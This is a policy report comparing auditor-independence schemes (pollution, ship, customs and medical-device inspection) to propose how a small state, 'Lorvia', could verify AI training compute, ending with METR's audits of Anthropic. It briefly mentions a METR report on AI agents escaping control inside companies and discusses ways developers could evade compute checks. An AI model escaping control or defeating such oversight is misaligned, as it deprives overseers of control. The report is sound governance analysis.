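Global brands hire auditors to check working conditions at the factories that supply them. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) studied 16,795 of these audits, which one large auditing company conducted at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The study compared audits of the same factory over time, so lasting differences between factories could not explain the results.

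The average audit reported 6.5 violations. Auditors reported 8 percent fewer when the factory or its agent paid than when the brand did, and 4 percent fewer when the team included someone who had audited that factory before. Better-trained teams reported more violations, about one more when the team's best-trained member had taken nine of the company's courses rather than two. Teams with at least one woman reported 5 to 7 percent more violations than all-male teams.

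Short and colleagues had no back-checks, so they could not tell directly whether an auditor had missed a violation or the factory had corrected it. Their controls for earlier audits reduce this problem but cannot eliminate it.

Their result for payment is much less dramatic than Gujarat's. One likely reason is that the brands nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so the factories had little opportunity to shop for a lenient auditor. The studies measured different things, so the sizes of their effects can't be compared directly. Still, together with the New York results, they suggest that preventing the audited company from choosing its auditor matters at least as much as preventing it from paying the auditor. If Lorvia cannot set up a central fund immediately, it should still assign the auditors itself.

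The case for frequent rotation is weaker. A 4 percent drop in reported violations is a small loss if a returning auditor already understands how a data centre keeps its records. Duflo and colleagues similarly note that financial auditors need time to learn a client's books, and suggest that assignments of more than a year may be better in such cases. Lorvia could keep an audit firm at a site for two or three years but change some of its auditors each year.

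### Carbon credits

Carbon credits have recently revived the argument about auditors whose clients choose and pay them. Each credit is supposed to represent a tonne of carbon dioxide that a project has kept out of the atmosphere. Giles and Coglianese (2025), in *Auditors can't save carbon offsets*, say that more than 80 percent of issued credits might not reflect real reductions. *Effectiveness of Carbon Pricing and Compensation Instruments* (2025) cites a meta-analysis of projects that had issued credits for almost a billion tonnes, which estimated that fewer than 16 percent of the credits were real. *More Than Half of Carbon Credit Auditors Have Signed Off on 'Overclaimed'*, Slashdot's summary of Giles and Coglianese's paper, reports that more than half of currently certified auditors had approved projects that later turned out to overclaim. In *Independent auditors overvalue credits of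 carbon projects, study finds* (2025), Giles blames the system and tells Mongabay that no auditor can be truly independent under it.

Verra, which runs a large crediting programme, replied in *Beyond the Headlines* that this argument misunderstands how third-party auditing works. According to reddmonitor's *Caveat emptor*, the auditors' association says that its members only check whether a project follows the programme's rules, and that the programme is responsible for issuing credits. This second reply is partly convincing, because if the rules are too generous, an honest auditor will approve too many credits no matter who pays. The count of auditors is also weak evidence, since an auditor who reviews hundreds of projects will probably approve a bad one eventually. The carbon market also lacks a comparison group, like the one in Gujarat, of auditors assigned and paid by someone other than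 the audited party.

The carbon market shows the risk of asking auditors to judge a quantity that nobody can measure. *Auditing Carbon Offsets Integrity Failures in the VCM* (Transparency International U.S., 2025) describes American projects to capture methane from livestock manure, in which auditors approved credits based on inflated assumptions about how much methane the farms would have released without the projects.

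Training compute is easier to verify, but it also depends on an assumption about how close the chips run to their peak speed. If a developer uses 4,000 H100s for 80 days at 40 percent of peak speed, the run takes about 1.09 × 10^25 FLOP, above a threshold of 10^25. If the auditor accepts the developer's figure of 35 percent, the total falls to 9.6 × 10^24, below the threshold. Lorvia could prevent this by fixing the percentage in its rules, or by requiring measurements to support any lower figure. It could also look for the pattern that exposed Gujarat's auditors, an unlikely number of reports just below the limit.

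### How far the results apply to AI

AI audits have so far looked more like Gujarat's old system than its new one. AI companies largely control what evaluators assess, who the evaluators are, who pays them and what becomes public, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that an auditor with no financial stake in a company may still believe that future work or continued access depends on favourable findings. Lorvia could use a central fund so that auditors don't rely on companies for their fees, but to secure their access it would also have to give them a legal right to enter data centres and see usage records.

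The back-check is the hardest part of the Gujarat experiment to copy. The colleges could return to a factory ten days later because it was still running and any competent laboratory could take another sample. A training run may have ended months before the first auditor arrives, so the second auditor can only re-examine the remaining evidence, mainly billing records, usage logs and meter readings. If the provider altered the logs before the first audit, both auditors will calculate the same wrong total, and the back-check will wrongly confirm the first audit.

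Lorvia could make later changes to the logs detectable even if its officials don't understand the logs. Each day, the provider would send the government a cryptographic fingerprint of that day's logs, a short code that no longer matches if anyone changes them. Officials would only have to store the codes, and an auditor could later compare them with the logs. This would not expose logs that were false from the start, so the auditor would also need a source the provider doesn't control, such as the electricity company's meter readings.

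Violations may also be too rare for back-checks to reveal much about an auditor. At Gujarat's old rate of false reporting, repeating 20 readings would turn up about six false ones on average. Lorvia would have at most 34 training runs of 10^25 FLOP to audit each year, so if it repeated 20 percent of audits, as Gujarat did, it would repeat only about seven. If one audit in 50 was false, it would find a false one about once every seven years. Lorvia could still pay auditors for calculating compute totals accurately, but an auditor could do that well for years and then hide a run that broke the rules.

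Planting deliberate errors would provide more evidence. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical scheme in which the principal secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. They considered back-checks a good substitute in Gujarat because pollution varies on its own. For training runs, secret changes may be more useful than back-checks. Lorvia could delete 500 chips from one customer's usage file before giving it to the auditor, then see whether the auditor notices that the file no longer matches the bill. This would cost almost nothing, unlike a real test run.

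Such tests would catch a lazy auditor more reliably than a corrupt one. An auditor who finds an unexplained gap has a reason to report it, because Lorvia may have put it there. But an auditor whom a developer has paid to overlook a particular run knows that the gap left by that run is real, and can ignore it while reporting all the others.

The Gujarat experiment also involved much less money. The factories were small or medium-sized, with less than about $2 million in capital investment, and auditors received around $900 per audit under the new rules. The experiment did not test whether the same safeguards would work if a much richer developer secretly paid the auditor or a foreign government put pressure on them.

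Random assignment also works better with many auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year. If Lorvia had only three, a developer would have a one-in-three chance of getting the auditor it preferred, and could try to win over the other two. The Gujarat remedies can also make auditors more honest but not the cloud provider whose records they check, because Lorvia can't assign providers at random.

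Back-checks would also expose more of an AI developer's secrets than a factory's, because a second team reading training code doubles the number of outsiders who have seen it, while a second sample of waste water reveals little. Developers would have less reason to object if back-checkers worked from chip-hours, bills and power readings and asked for code only when those didn't match.

### Borrowing a second auditor

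Gujarat already had competent back-checkers in its engineering colleges, which were certified to audit an even more polluting class of factory. They could not audit the factories in the experiment, so they had no business to win or lose. Lorvia has only its four officials, who had a 5 percent chance of detecting a false report in the earlier example. If Lorvia repeated 20 percent of audits, as Gujarat did, and used experts who recognised nine in ten false reports, the chance would be 18 percent. The auditor has $3 million at stake, so its expected cost from a false report would rise from $150,000 to $540,000, well above the $200,000 in business it was trying to keep.

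Lorvia could share those experts with other states. Suppose ten states of its size do this, and each back-check takes two specialists two weeks. At 34 training runs per state, repeating 20 percent of the audits would mean 68 back-checks a year, enough to keep about six specialists busy. On its own, Lorvia would have to hire two specialists but would have only about 14 weeks of work for them each year. If one audit in 50 was false, the joint team would encounter between one and two false audits a year, so it would learn about an unreliable auditor much sooner than Lorvia could alone.

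A state could also borrow experts from a larger one. Britain's offer of help from its AI Security Institute is a start, although advising a government is very different from inspecting a foreign company's records. University laboratories could do some of the work, as colleges did in Gujarat, provided they didn't depend on the same cloud companies for computing power or research money.

Borrowed experts may not stay independent. Duflo and colleagues followed the new system for only two years and warned that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors. A team of six that sees the same few audit firms every year would be vulnerable to this. The states could occasionally send the same case to two back-checkers who don't know about each other. Lorvia should also keep the sample secret until the inspection.

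Which government lends the experts matters most when the cloud provider is foreign. The government with the most experts may well be the provider's home government, and its experts would then have the same divided loyalty as the provider. Lorvia would do better to borrow back-checkers from a third country, even if they were less expert. It would also have to secure their right of entry in advance, because a provider with something to hide will object to foreign inspectors on security grounds.

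## States that hired private inspectors: ships, customs and medical devices

Other small countries have relied on foreign inspectors, as Lorvia would. Private societies have surveyed ships for governments for more than a century. Private firms began valuing imports for developing countries in the 1980s, and private bodies have certified medical devices in the European Union since the 1990s. Each system failed publicly at least once, and governments repaired each in a different way.

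### Classification societies and the IMO code

A ship's flag state, the country that registers it, must survey the ship and certify that it meets treaty rules on safety and pollution. Many flag states have large fleets and few surveyors, and some of their ships never visit the country. According to training material from TRACECA, a transport programme linking Europe, the Caucasus and Central Asia, virtually all maritime administrations find it necessary to delegate some or all of this work. They delegate it to classification societies.

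Classification societies began in the eighteenth century by telling insurers which ships were sound. They still write technical rules for hulls and machinery and inspect ships against them. The shipowner chooses and pays the society, which often also issues the treaty certificates on the flag state's behalf. The same payment arrangement led to many false reports in Gujarat.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) is the UN agency for shipping. IMO's *Code for Recognized Organizations (RO Code)* (2013) sets the terms on which a flag state may delegate ship inspection and certification to a classification society. The society and its surveyors may not design, build, own or maintain what they certify. The society is as responsible for a subcontractor's work as for its own. When an owner changes societies for safety reasons, the new society must ask the flag state whether the ship needs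 a full inspection before it issues certificates, which makes it harder for owners to shop for a lenient society.

The code also forbids a society from depending substantially on a single company for revenue. Thousands of companies own ships, so a large society can easily comply. An AI auditor that worked only in Lorvia probably couldn't meet the same rule, because one hyperscaler owns 71 percent of the country's chips. Even an auditor with clients in 30 countries might earn most of its income from the same three hyperscalers.

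The code is weaker on supervision. Flag states must verify that their societies comply, but the chapter on how to do so is only guidance. It recommends extra ship surveys and staff who know the rules well. Several states that use the same society may supervise it together under a written agreement.

Since 2016 IMO has also audited its member states about once every seven years, including on how they supervise their classification societies. IMO can't fine a state that does badly, but the audits affect how ports treat ships under the Paris MoU, an agreement among the maritime authorities of most European coastal states and Canada to inspect foreign ships. Ports inspect low-risk ships less often. According to Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), a ship can qualify as low-risk only if its flag state has a good inspection record and has submitted evidence of an IMO audit. Shipowners therefore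 have a reason to care whether their flag state takes part in the audits.

### The *Erika* and the *Prestige*

The *Erika*, a 24-year-old tanker under the Maltese flag, broke in two off Brittany in December 1999 and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. It had been certified by the Italian classification society RINA, which had taken over from a French society, Bureau Veritas, when the owner switched the year before. A few weeks before the accident, a RINA surveyor had noticed corrosion but let the ship keep sailing until a fuller inspection, due in January.

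In November 2002 the *Prestige*, a Bahamas-flagged tanker, began to break up off north-western Spain. It sank six days later, after Spain had ordered it away from the coast, and about 63,000 tonnes of oil escaped. The ship was two years older than the *Erika* had been when it sank. The American Bureau of Shipping (ABS) had surveyed the *Prestige* in Dubai that May.

Port inspectors had also boarded the *Erika* in the years before it sank. Such inspectors mostly check documents, equipment and the parts of a ship they can easily reach. They rarely climb into ballast tanks, where the *Erika*'s corrosion was worst. A second inspection adds little if it skips the same places as the first, and a back-check of an AI audit would have the same weakness if it relied on the same logs as the audit.

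Before the *Erika*, EU law set standards for the societies but left most supervision to member states. Afterwards, the EU gave the European Commission a much larger role and created a maritime safety agency, whose inspectors visit the societies' offices and the ships they certify. Under rules adopted in 2009, the Commission reassesses each society at least every two years. It can fine a society up to 5 percent of its average annual turnover from the work the rules cover, or withdraw its recognition. DGRM's *Recognized Organizations (ROs)*, a page from Portugal's maritime authority, defines a recognised organisation as one recognised under the EU regulation. Small member states can therefore rely on a shared assessment that they could not easily carry out alone.

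Large tanker spills have since become rare in Europe. Better supervision may have contributed, but governments also phased out single-hull tankers like these two over the same period, so the decline doesn't show how much the supervision achieved.

### Who pays for a wrong certificate

In 2008 a Paris court convicted RINA, the oil company Total, and the *Erika*'s owner and manager of causing pollution. It fined RINA €375,000 and made the four jointly liable for about €192 million in damages. RINA argued that it shared Malta's sovereign immunity because it had certified the ship on Malta's behalf. The argument failed, and France's highest court upheld the convictions in 2012.

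Spain had less success when it sued ABS in New York. In 2012 a federal appeals court ruled that Spain had not shown that ABS acted recklessly. Spain was neither the flag state nor a client of ABS, so it had no contract to rely on. The other members of an AI agreement would be in Spain's position if Lorvia's auditor missed a training run.

American courts have also hesitated to hold the societies liable because their fees are so small compared with the possible damages. In a 1993 case over a cruise ship, the same appeals court contrasted the $85,000 that ABS had charged with the $264 million the owner sought. An auditor that had to insure against damages 3,000 times its fee would charge far more or refuse the work. EU law takes a middle course. If a court holds a member state liable for an accident, the state can recover the money from a society whose gross negligence caused it. For ordinary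 negligence, the state may cap what the society owes, but at no less than €4 million for deaths and injuries or €2 million for property damage.

The dispute over immunity continued after the *Al Salam Boccaccio 98*, a ferry under Panama's flag, sank in the Red Sea in 2006, killing more than 1,000 people. Relatives and survivors sued RINA, which had certified the ship, in Genoa. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice held that certifying a ship for a fee under a private contract is normally a commercial activity, and that immunity would protect RINA only if it had exercised public powers.

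Lorvia might create this problem by accident. An auditor with a statutory right to enter data centres exercises something close to public power, so it could claim Lorvia's immunity if another state sued it. Lorvia would then be responsible to its treaty partners for the auditor's mistake, and only Lorvia could hold the auditor accountable. Lorvia could avoid this by requiring auditors to waive immunity in their contracts and carry insurance up to a fixed amount.

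### Measuring the societies in port

Outsiders can use port inspections to compare the societies. In 2025 the Paris MoU authorities made 16,474 inspections and detained ships 688 times, or about once in 24 inspections. Asia-Pacific authorities made another 35,546 inspections, according to *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025*. When Paris MoU inspectors detain a ship, they also decide whether the society that certified it was responsible for the fault. Most faults develop after the survey or come from how the crew runs the ship, so the society is to blame for only a small share of detentions.

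| Society | Inspections, 2023–2025 | Detentions attributed to the society | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Bureau of Shipping | 6,270 | 5 | 0.08% |
| RINA | 6,878 | 25 | 0.36% |
| Phoenix Register of Shipping | 700 | 8 | 1.1% |
| Bulgarian Register of Shipping | 273 | 11 | 4.0% |
| Societies not listed by name | 342 | 35 | 10.2% |

ABS and RINA are now both in the highest of the four performance classes. The worst rate in the table is more than 100 times the best. Owners of badly maintained ships probably choose lenient societies, so a poor score partly reflects the condition of the ships and not just the societies' work. Paris MoU reports that the number of serious faults attributable to societies remained high in 2025, and that the quality of some societies has measurably declined.

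The same data show that a small state can delegate successfully. The Marshall Islands has about 40,000 people and one of the world's largest fleets, and a private company in Virginia runs its ship register. Ports in the Paris MoU detained its ships in 3.2 percent of inspections between 2023 and 2025, compared with about 4 percent for all ships. Malta, the *Erika*'s flag state, had a rate of 2.8 percent, about the same as Britain's. Other states that rely on fees from foreign owners had much higher rates, including 23 percent for the Comoros and 32 percent for Cameroon.

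A state's size evidently matters less than whether it has a reason to supervise its classification societies. The Marshall Islands has such a reason because it would lose customers if ports began to treat its flag as a sign of unsafe ships. Lorvia would have a similar incentive if treaty partners published how often their back-checks contradicted its reports, and inspected states with poor records more often.

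Lorvia would struggle to produce such statistics itself. The Paris MoU ranks a society only after 60 inspections in three years, and uses a formula to separate good performance from luck. If N is the number of inspections and the acceptable rate of detentions is 2 percent, a society does significantly better than that when its detentions number fewer than:

0.02N − 0.5 − 1.645 × √(N × 0.02 × 0.98)

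This limit stays below zero until N reaches about 180, so until then even a perfect record could be luck. At a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, Lorvia would repeat about seven audits a year, so it would need about 26 years to show that an auditor was better than the 2 percent standard. Ten states that pooled 68 back-checks a year would need less than three years if they all used one auditor, or eight years if three auditors shared the work equally.

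Port inspections also depend on ships coming into port. Paris MoU officials worry about substandard ships that sail past their coasts without stopping, and about ships with false flags and fraudulent certificates. An AI developer can avoid detection in the same way by training on chips that no provider or auditor monitors.

### Hiring inspectors to check customs officers

In many developing countries, importers bribed customs officers to record goods at less than their real value. In 1985 Indonesia hired the Geneva firm SGS to inspect its imports before they left the exporting country. *Integrity for Hire* (Yang 2008) counts 50 countries that had tried this preshipment inspection by the end of 2000. Most hired SGS or one of three other large European firms, including Cotecna.

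An inspector visited the exporter's premises or the port, recorded the quantity, type and value of the goods, often sealed the container, and sent a report to the importing government. Customs officers still collected the duty. The finance ministry, which usually supervised the programme, could compare the duty an importer had paid with the duty owed according to the inspector's figures, and investigate any large difference. The inspection firm charged about 1 percent of the value of the goods, with a minimum of around $250 per shipment, and in most countries the government paid the fee.

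This design avoids two weaknesses of ship surveys. The importer usually doesn't choose or pay the inspector, and the inspector's figures are used to check someone else's. To apply the design to AI monitoring, Lorvia would hire a firm to estimate each data centre's training compute from power readings, and would compare the estimates with the provider's own report.

Yang compared the import duties countries collected before and after they introduced the programmes, using data for 1980 to 2000. Collections rose by 15 to 30 percent in the first five years. For every $100 of imports, a typical government paid $0.90 in fees and, on Yang's most cautious estimate, collected $2.29 more in duties.

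Governments chose when to hire the firms, so other reforms could have produced the gain. A general improvement in tax collection would probably have raised revenue from other taxes too, but Yang found no matching rise. The result also held when Yang looked only at periods in which the national leader, finance minister and head of customs stayed the same. But only 19 countries in the data had figures from both before and after a programme began, and Yang regards the larger gains in later years as more speculative.

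Yang also compared the imports a country recorded with the exports other countries reported sending there, much as journalists compared Malaysia's trade records with Megaspeed's data centres. In the early years of a programme, recorded imports rose by about 7 percent relative to those exports, as importers and officials understated values less. The improvement disappeared in programmes older than five years. Importers may have found new methods of evasion, or governments may have stopped using the inspectors' reports.

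### How importers avoided the inspectors

From late 1989 the Philippine inspection programme covered goods from nine Asian countries but exempted shipments worth less than $5,000. Importers stayed below the limit by splitting orders or understating their value. In 1990 the government extended inspection to smaller shipments by lowering the limit to $2,500 and then to $500. *Can Enforcement Backfire?* (Yang, 2008) used goods from other countries as a comparison group because they were not subject to inspection.

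The share of imports in the $500 to $5,000 range fell by about 1.6 percentage points, as the government had hoped. But the share going to export processing zones, which were exempt from duty, rose by 2.7 points. The shift was larger for goods with high tariffs, which suggests that importers wanted to avoid the tax rather than inspection delays. Yang could not rule out that total evasion stayed the same.

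The change also left the government about $37 million worse off, after some small savings. Inspecting the small shipments cost about $28 million, because nearly all of them incurred a minimum fee of $225, but recovered only about $22 million in duties. The government then lost another $33 million in duties from the move to export zones.

A treaty with a very low training threshold could have similar results. An auditor's trip to a server room with 16 chips costs nearly as much as a trip to one with 1,000, but the smaller room can do far less training. And if Lorvia monitored only rented chips, a developer planning an illegal run would have a reason to buy its own. Lorvia would do better to look for unmonitored clusters before lowering the threshold for those it already monitors.

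Other economists have found less consistent results. *Tariff Evasion and Customs Corruption* (Cadot, Anson and Olarreaga, 2006) presents a model of fraud and collusion between importers and customs officers in which inspection could increase or reduce fraud. One plausible reason for an increase is that a corrupt officer can learn from an accurate report how much the importer is hiding, and so how large a bribe to demand. The paper's 2003 version reports that inspection reduced fraud in the Philippines, increased it in Argentina and had no significant effect in Indonesia.

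The two findings for the Philippines are compatible, since Yang's study examined one extension of the programme while most of the world's goods were still exempt. The results for Argentina and Indonesia are also consistent with the average gain across many countries, but they show that a single government can't count on achieving it. Johnson (2001), in *Committing to Civil Service Reform*, concludes that inspection will be more of a burden on the budget than a cure if a government does nothing else about corruption in customs.

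### The contracts in Pakistan

The hiring itself may be corrupt. In September 1994 Benazir Bhutto's government in Pakistan signed inspection contracts with SGS and Cotecna. The newspaper Dawn later printed an order by a Swiss investigating magistrate, who found that the two firms had paid almost $12 million in commissions to two offshore companies. The magistrate said Bhutto and her husband, Asif Ali Zardari, were the beneficial owners of one of the offshore companies, and found Bhutto guilty of taking part in money laundering.

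The order was open to challenge and never became final. Zardari's own Swiss conviction did not stand either, according to JURIST's *Pakistan officials urge Switzerland to reopen Zardari corruption investigation* (2010). In Pakistan, a judge acquitted the other defendants and held that Zardari, by then president, was immune from prosecution. The Express Tribune's *Court decides SGS case after 13 years* reported that the judge also issued arrest warrants for several SGS officials who had not appeared.

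If the magistrate was right, the monitor bribed the people who hired it in return for a contract to collect fees from the state. Tirole's model leaves out bribes in this direction. Random assignment and fixed fees protect an auditor from the companies it inspects, but they don't prevent a minister from selling the contract. Lorvia's treaty partners could ask to see the bids and the final contract. The IMO code already requires flag states to report which societies they have authorised and on what conditions.

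Pakistan later cancelled its contract with SGS. The company sought $120 million in damages before an international tribunal, according to Swissinfo's *SGS sues Pakistani government for $120 million*. Lorvia's contracts would need a clause that lets it dismiss an auditor on stated grounds without facing such a claim.

### Learning from the inspectors, or depending on them

The World Bank (2001) called preshipment inspection a second-best policy for countries with serious customs problems. Many governments hoped to use it while they trained their own officers. In *The Evolution of Customs Valuation in the Developing World*, Mikuriya (2009) examined how this turned out in Bangladesh, Kenya, the Philippines and Togo.

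There was little evidence that customs services had acquired the firms' skills or technology. Governments often depended on expensive contracts for years because they feared losing revenue if they ended them. The firms had no interest in training officials who would replace them, and the governments lacked the staff to supervise the firms. Only governments that seriously tried to reform customs directly were able to leave the programme. Mikuriya headed the World Customs Organization, which represents customs services, so he may have favoured them over the firms, but the explanation fits the incentives on both sides.

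The number of traditional inspection contracts fell from 41 in 2001 to 14 in 2008, by the industry's count. By 2008, another 17 customs services were buying inspection on arrival or help with choosing which goods to inspect. A World Trade Organization agreement in force since 2017 bars members from requiring preshipment inspection for customs valuation or tariff classification.

Lorvia's four officials could easily become dependent in the same way. They could reduce the risk by attending every inspection and keeping the records themselves, so that a new auditor could start with the old one's data. Lorvia could also hold back part of the fee until one of its officials had reconciled a set of usage logs without help. Four people still could not do the work of a full inspectorate, but they would be better at choosing auditors and recognising bad work.

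Outside checks also affect whether dependence on private inspectors is harmful. The Marshall Islands has relied on private firms for decades with good results, but foreign ports also inspect its ships thousands of times every three years. Customs ministries that depended on SGS had no comparable outside check on its work.

### The PIP breast implants

Before selling a high-risk medical device in the EU, a manufacturer needs a certificate from a notified body, usually a private company that a national government has approved. The manufacturer chooses and pays the body, and the certificate is valid throughout the EU. The German company TÜV Rheinland certified the French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), which for years filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. According to FDAnews' *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit* (2015), more than 400,000 women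 in 68 countries received PIP implants before they came off the market in 2010.

TÜV Rheinland inspected PIP regularly but announced its visits in advance, and PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before the inspectors arrived. French officials discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptured implants. PIP soon went bankrupt, so patients and distributors sued TÜV Rheinland. If an AI developer were a shell company, its auditor could become the main target of lawsuits for the same reason.

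German and French courts disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland was liable. German courts rejected claims against the company in 2013 and again on appeal (CMS 2017). A court in Toulon found it liable in 2013. A French appeal court reversed that decision in 2015, but France's highest court overturned the reversal in 2018, and the Paris appeal court found the company negligent in 2021.

One of the German patients, Elisabeth Schmitt, took her case as far as the EU's Court of Justice. She argued that TÜV Rheinland could have discovered the fraud from PIP's invoices and delivery notes, which would have shown that the company wasn't buying enough approved silicone. *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (Palmer and Campbell, 2017) explains that the court held that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but left it to national law whether patients could claim damages from them.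 A notified body had no general duty to visit without warning, test devices or read business records, but it had to investigate once there was evidence that a device might not comply. Germany's highest civil court then dismissed Schmitt's claim.

An auditor could use that standard as an excuse for not looking. Lorvia's contracts should specify what an auditor must compare every time, such as chip-hours with electricity use, and how large a difference must be before the auditor has to investigate it.

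### Joint assessments

Before PIP, each national authority approved and supervised its own country's notified bodies, and other EU countries had to accept the certificates those bodies issued. A lenient authority could therefore put patients across the EU at risk. In 2013 the EU introduced joint assessments, in which experts from the European Commission and other member states join the national authority's inspections of notified bodies. This lets them observe the authority's work as well as the body's.

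The EU also told notified bodies to visit factories without warning and to check whether a manufacturer had bought enough approved material for the number of devices it had made. Schmitt said this comparison would have exposed PIP.

Within a few years, the number of notified bodies for medical devices fell from about 80 to fewer than 60, as some lost their approval and others gave up the work. Stricter rules then required every remaining body to reapply, and only about 20 had succeeded when those rules took effect in 2021. Manufacturers couldn't get certificates in time, and in 2023 the EU postponed the deadlines for existing devices to 2027 and 2028.

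An AI agreement that began with strict accreditation might have the same shortage of auditors from the start. Members could prevent this by accrediting auditors before the monitoring duty took effect, and by approving some of them only for simple tasks such as reconciling bills. Joint assessments would otherwise suit Lorvia well. Specialists from other member states could judge an auditor's technical work, which Lorvia's own officials can't do. Their presence would also help convince partners that Lorvia had not chosen a lenient auditor.

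### How AI training differs

The Paris MoU's performance ranking for 2023 to 2025 lists 31 ship classification societies, so a flag state can usually replace a bad one. Far fewer firms can audit large AI training runs, and if Lorvia dismissed one, it might have only one left, or none. In that respect Lorvia is more like the customs ministries, which depended on four large firms.

AI monitoring also lacks a routine way for another government to check a private inspector's work. Governments can inspect foreign ships that enter their ports, and imported goods also leave a record in the exporting country. But a developer can send a trained model abroad in minutes without going through customs, and import records for chips show only how much training a data centre could do. An AI agreement would therefore have to create a right of foreign inspection.

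The largest difference between these cases and AI training may be how easily failures are discovered. Oil reached the French coast within two weeks of the *Erika*'s sinking, and customs revenue appears in the budget every year. PIP's fraud took about a decade to discover, even though surgeons could see the ruptured implants. An illegal training run might leave no visible sign if the developer kept the model to itself.

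The EU strengthened its supervision of ship societies and notified bodies only after these disasters became public. Lorvia's treaty partners can't count on a similar warning, so they would need to schedule joint assessments and planted tests from the start, even while every report showed compliance.

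## Audits of AI developers so far, and plans to license the auditors

The largest AI developers already let a few outside organisations examine their models and safety practices, and in July 2026 members of Congress proposed licensing such organisations. These assessors study how a company manages the risks of its models, whereas Lorvia wants to know whether anyone is training more than they have declared. But the assessors have seen internal records that few other outsiders have seen, and they have experience of audits in which the company decides what the auditor may publish.

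### Who assesses AI companies today

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced systems. It has run pilot assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. METR relies on donations and takes no money from AI companies or from employees of the leading ones. The British government's AI Security Institute is a donor, and the European AI Office, which supervises the most powerful models in the EU, pays METR for technical help. AI companies also give METR a good deal of free use of their models, which they could withdraw if METR annoyed them.

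Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names two other assessors: SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic wants evaluators who own no shares in it and don't depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture probably meets that standard because of its size, but it also has a partnership with Anthropic to sell services built on Anthropic's models. A business partner may hesitate to publish an embarrassing finding even if it could easily survive losing the contract.

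Outside evaluators' access has grown quickly. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised them ongoing access similar to an employee's and compared them to the supervisors regulators station inside banks. Anthropic also signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. By October, six METR employees were working in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic kept the right to require redactions.

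Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. He adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic could take back any authority METR has.

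METR's record partly answers the first complaint, since friendship with Anthropic evidently didn't stop it from criticizing the company publicly. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report on the risks of its models did not adequately support its own conclusion. Among other problems, the report relied on a survey that METR thought provided little evidence about overall risk. The complaint about authority is harder to answer, because METR's staff are at Anthropic only with the company's permission, whereas a bank can't send its government supervisors away.

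### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the study. METR held around fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR.

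METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate draws on an index of many benchmark scores, on which Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration.

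In its public risk report in August, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. METR also read a private version of the report. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic considered this more likely too high than too low, but also said it was plausible that the overall speed-up exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

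The wording mattered because Anthropic had set an early-warning threshold for risks from automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

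Anthropic's August sentence was accurate according to the company's central estimate, but only someone who had read both versions could see how much doubt the public version left out. A compute auditor could face the same problem if a developer declared 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP, just below a threshold of 10^25. The auditor would need the working papers behind that figure, including any that gave a higher estimate.

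Outsiders can't check METR's reasoning in the same way. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by stating that METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had secured the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing the redacted information.

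Audits can be published with less redaction than this. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and apart from redactions noted in the text, none of them had removed anything important to the report's conclusions. But that report dealt with the risk of AI agents escaping control inside the companies. Information about the pace of research is more valuable to competitors, and so are the figures a treaty would need, since Anthropic lists compute and training information as commercially sensitive.

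If METR had done the same work for Lorvia on the same terms, the four officials would have received its conclusion without most of the evidence. They couldn't have commissioned a back-check, and Lorvia's treaty partners would have had to trust both Lorvia and METR. That would have mattered because METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Lorvia should therefore insist that the government receive the full report and that developers be allowed to redact only the public version.

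The assessment also took about 27 person-weeks of labour. Lorvia's four officials could complete six or seven of that size in a year if they did nothing else. An audit of training compute should take less time, because the question is narrower. Cotra (2026), who works for METR but was giving her own views, worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing is more advanced than the science. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might undermine human control, and companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute. Auditing training compute avoids much of this difficulty, since an auditor can compare a declared total with chip-hours and bills.

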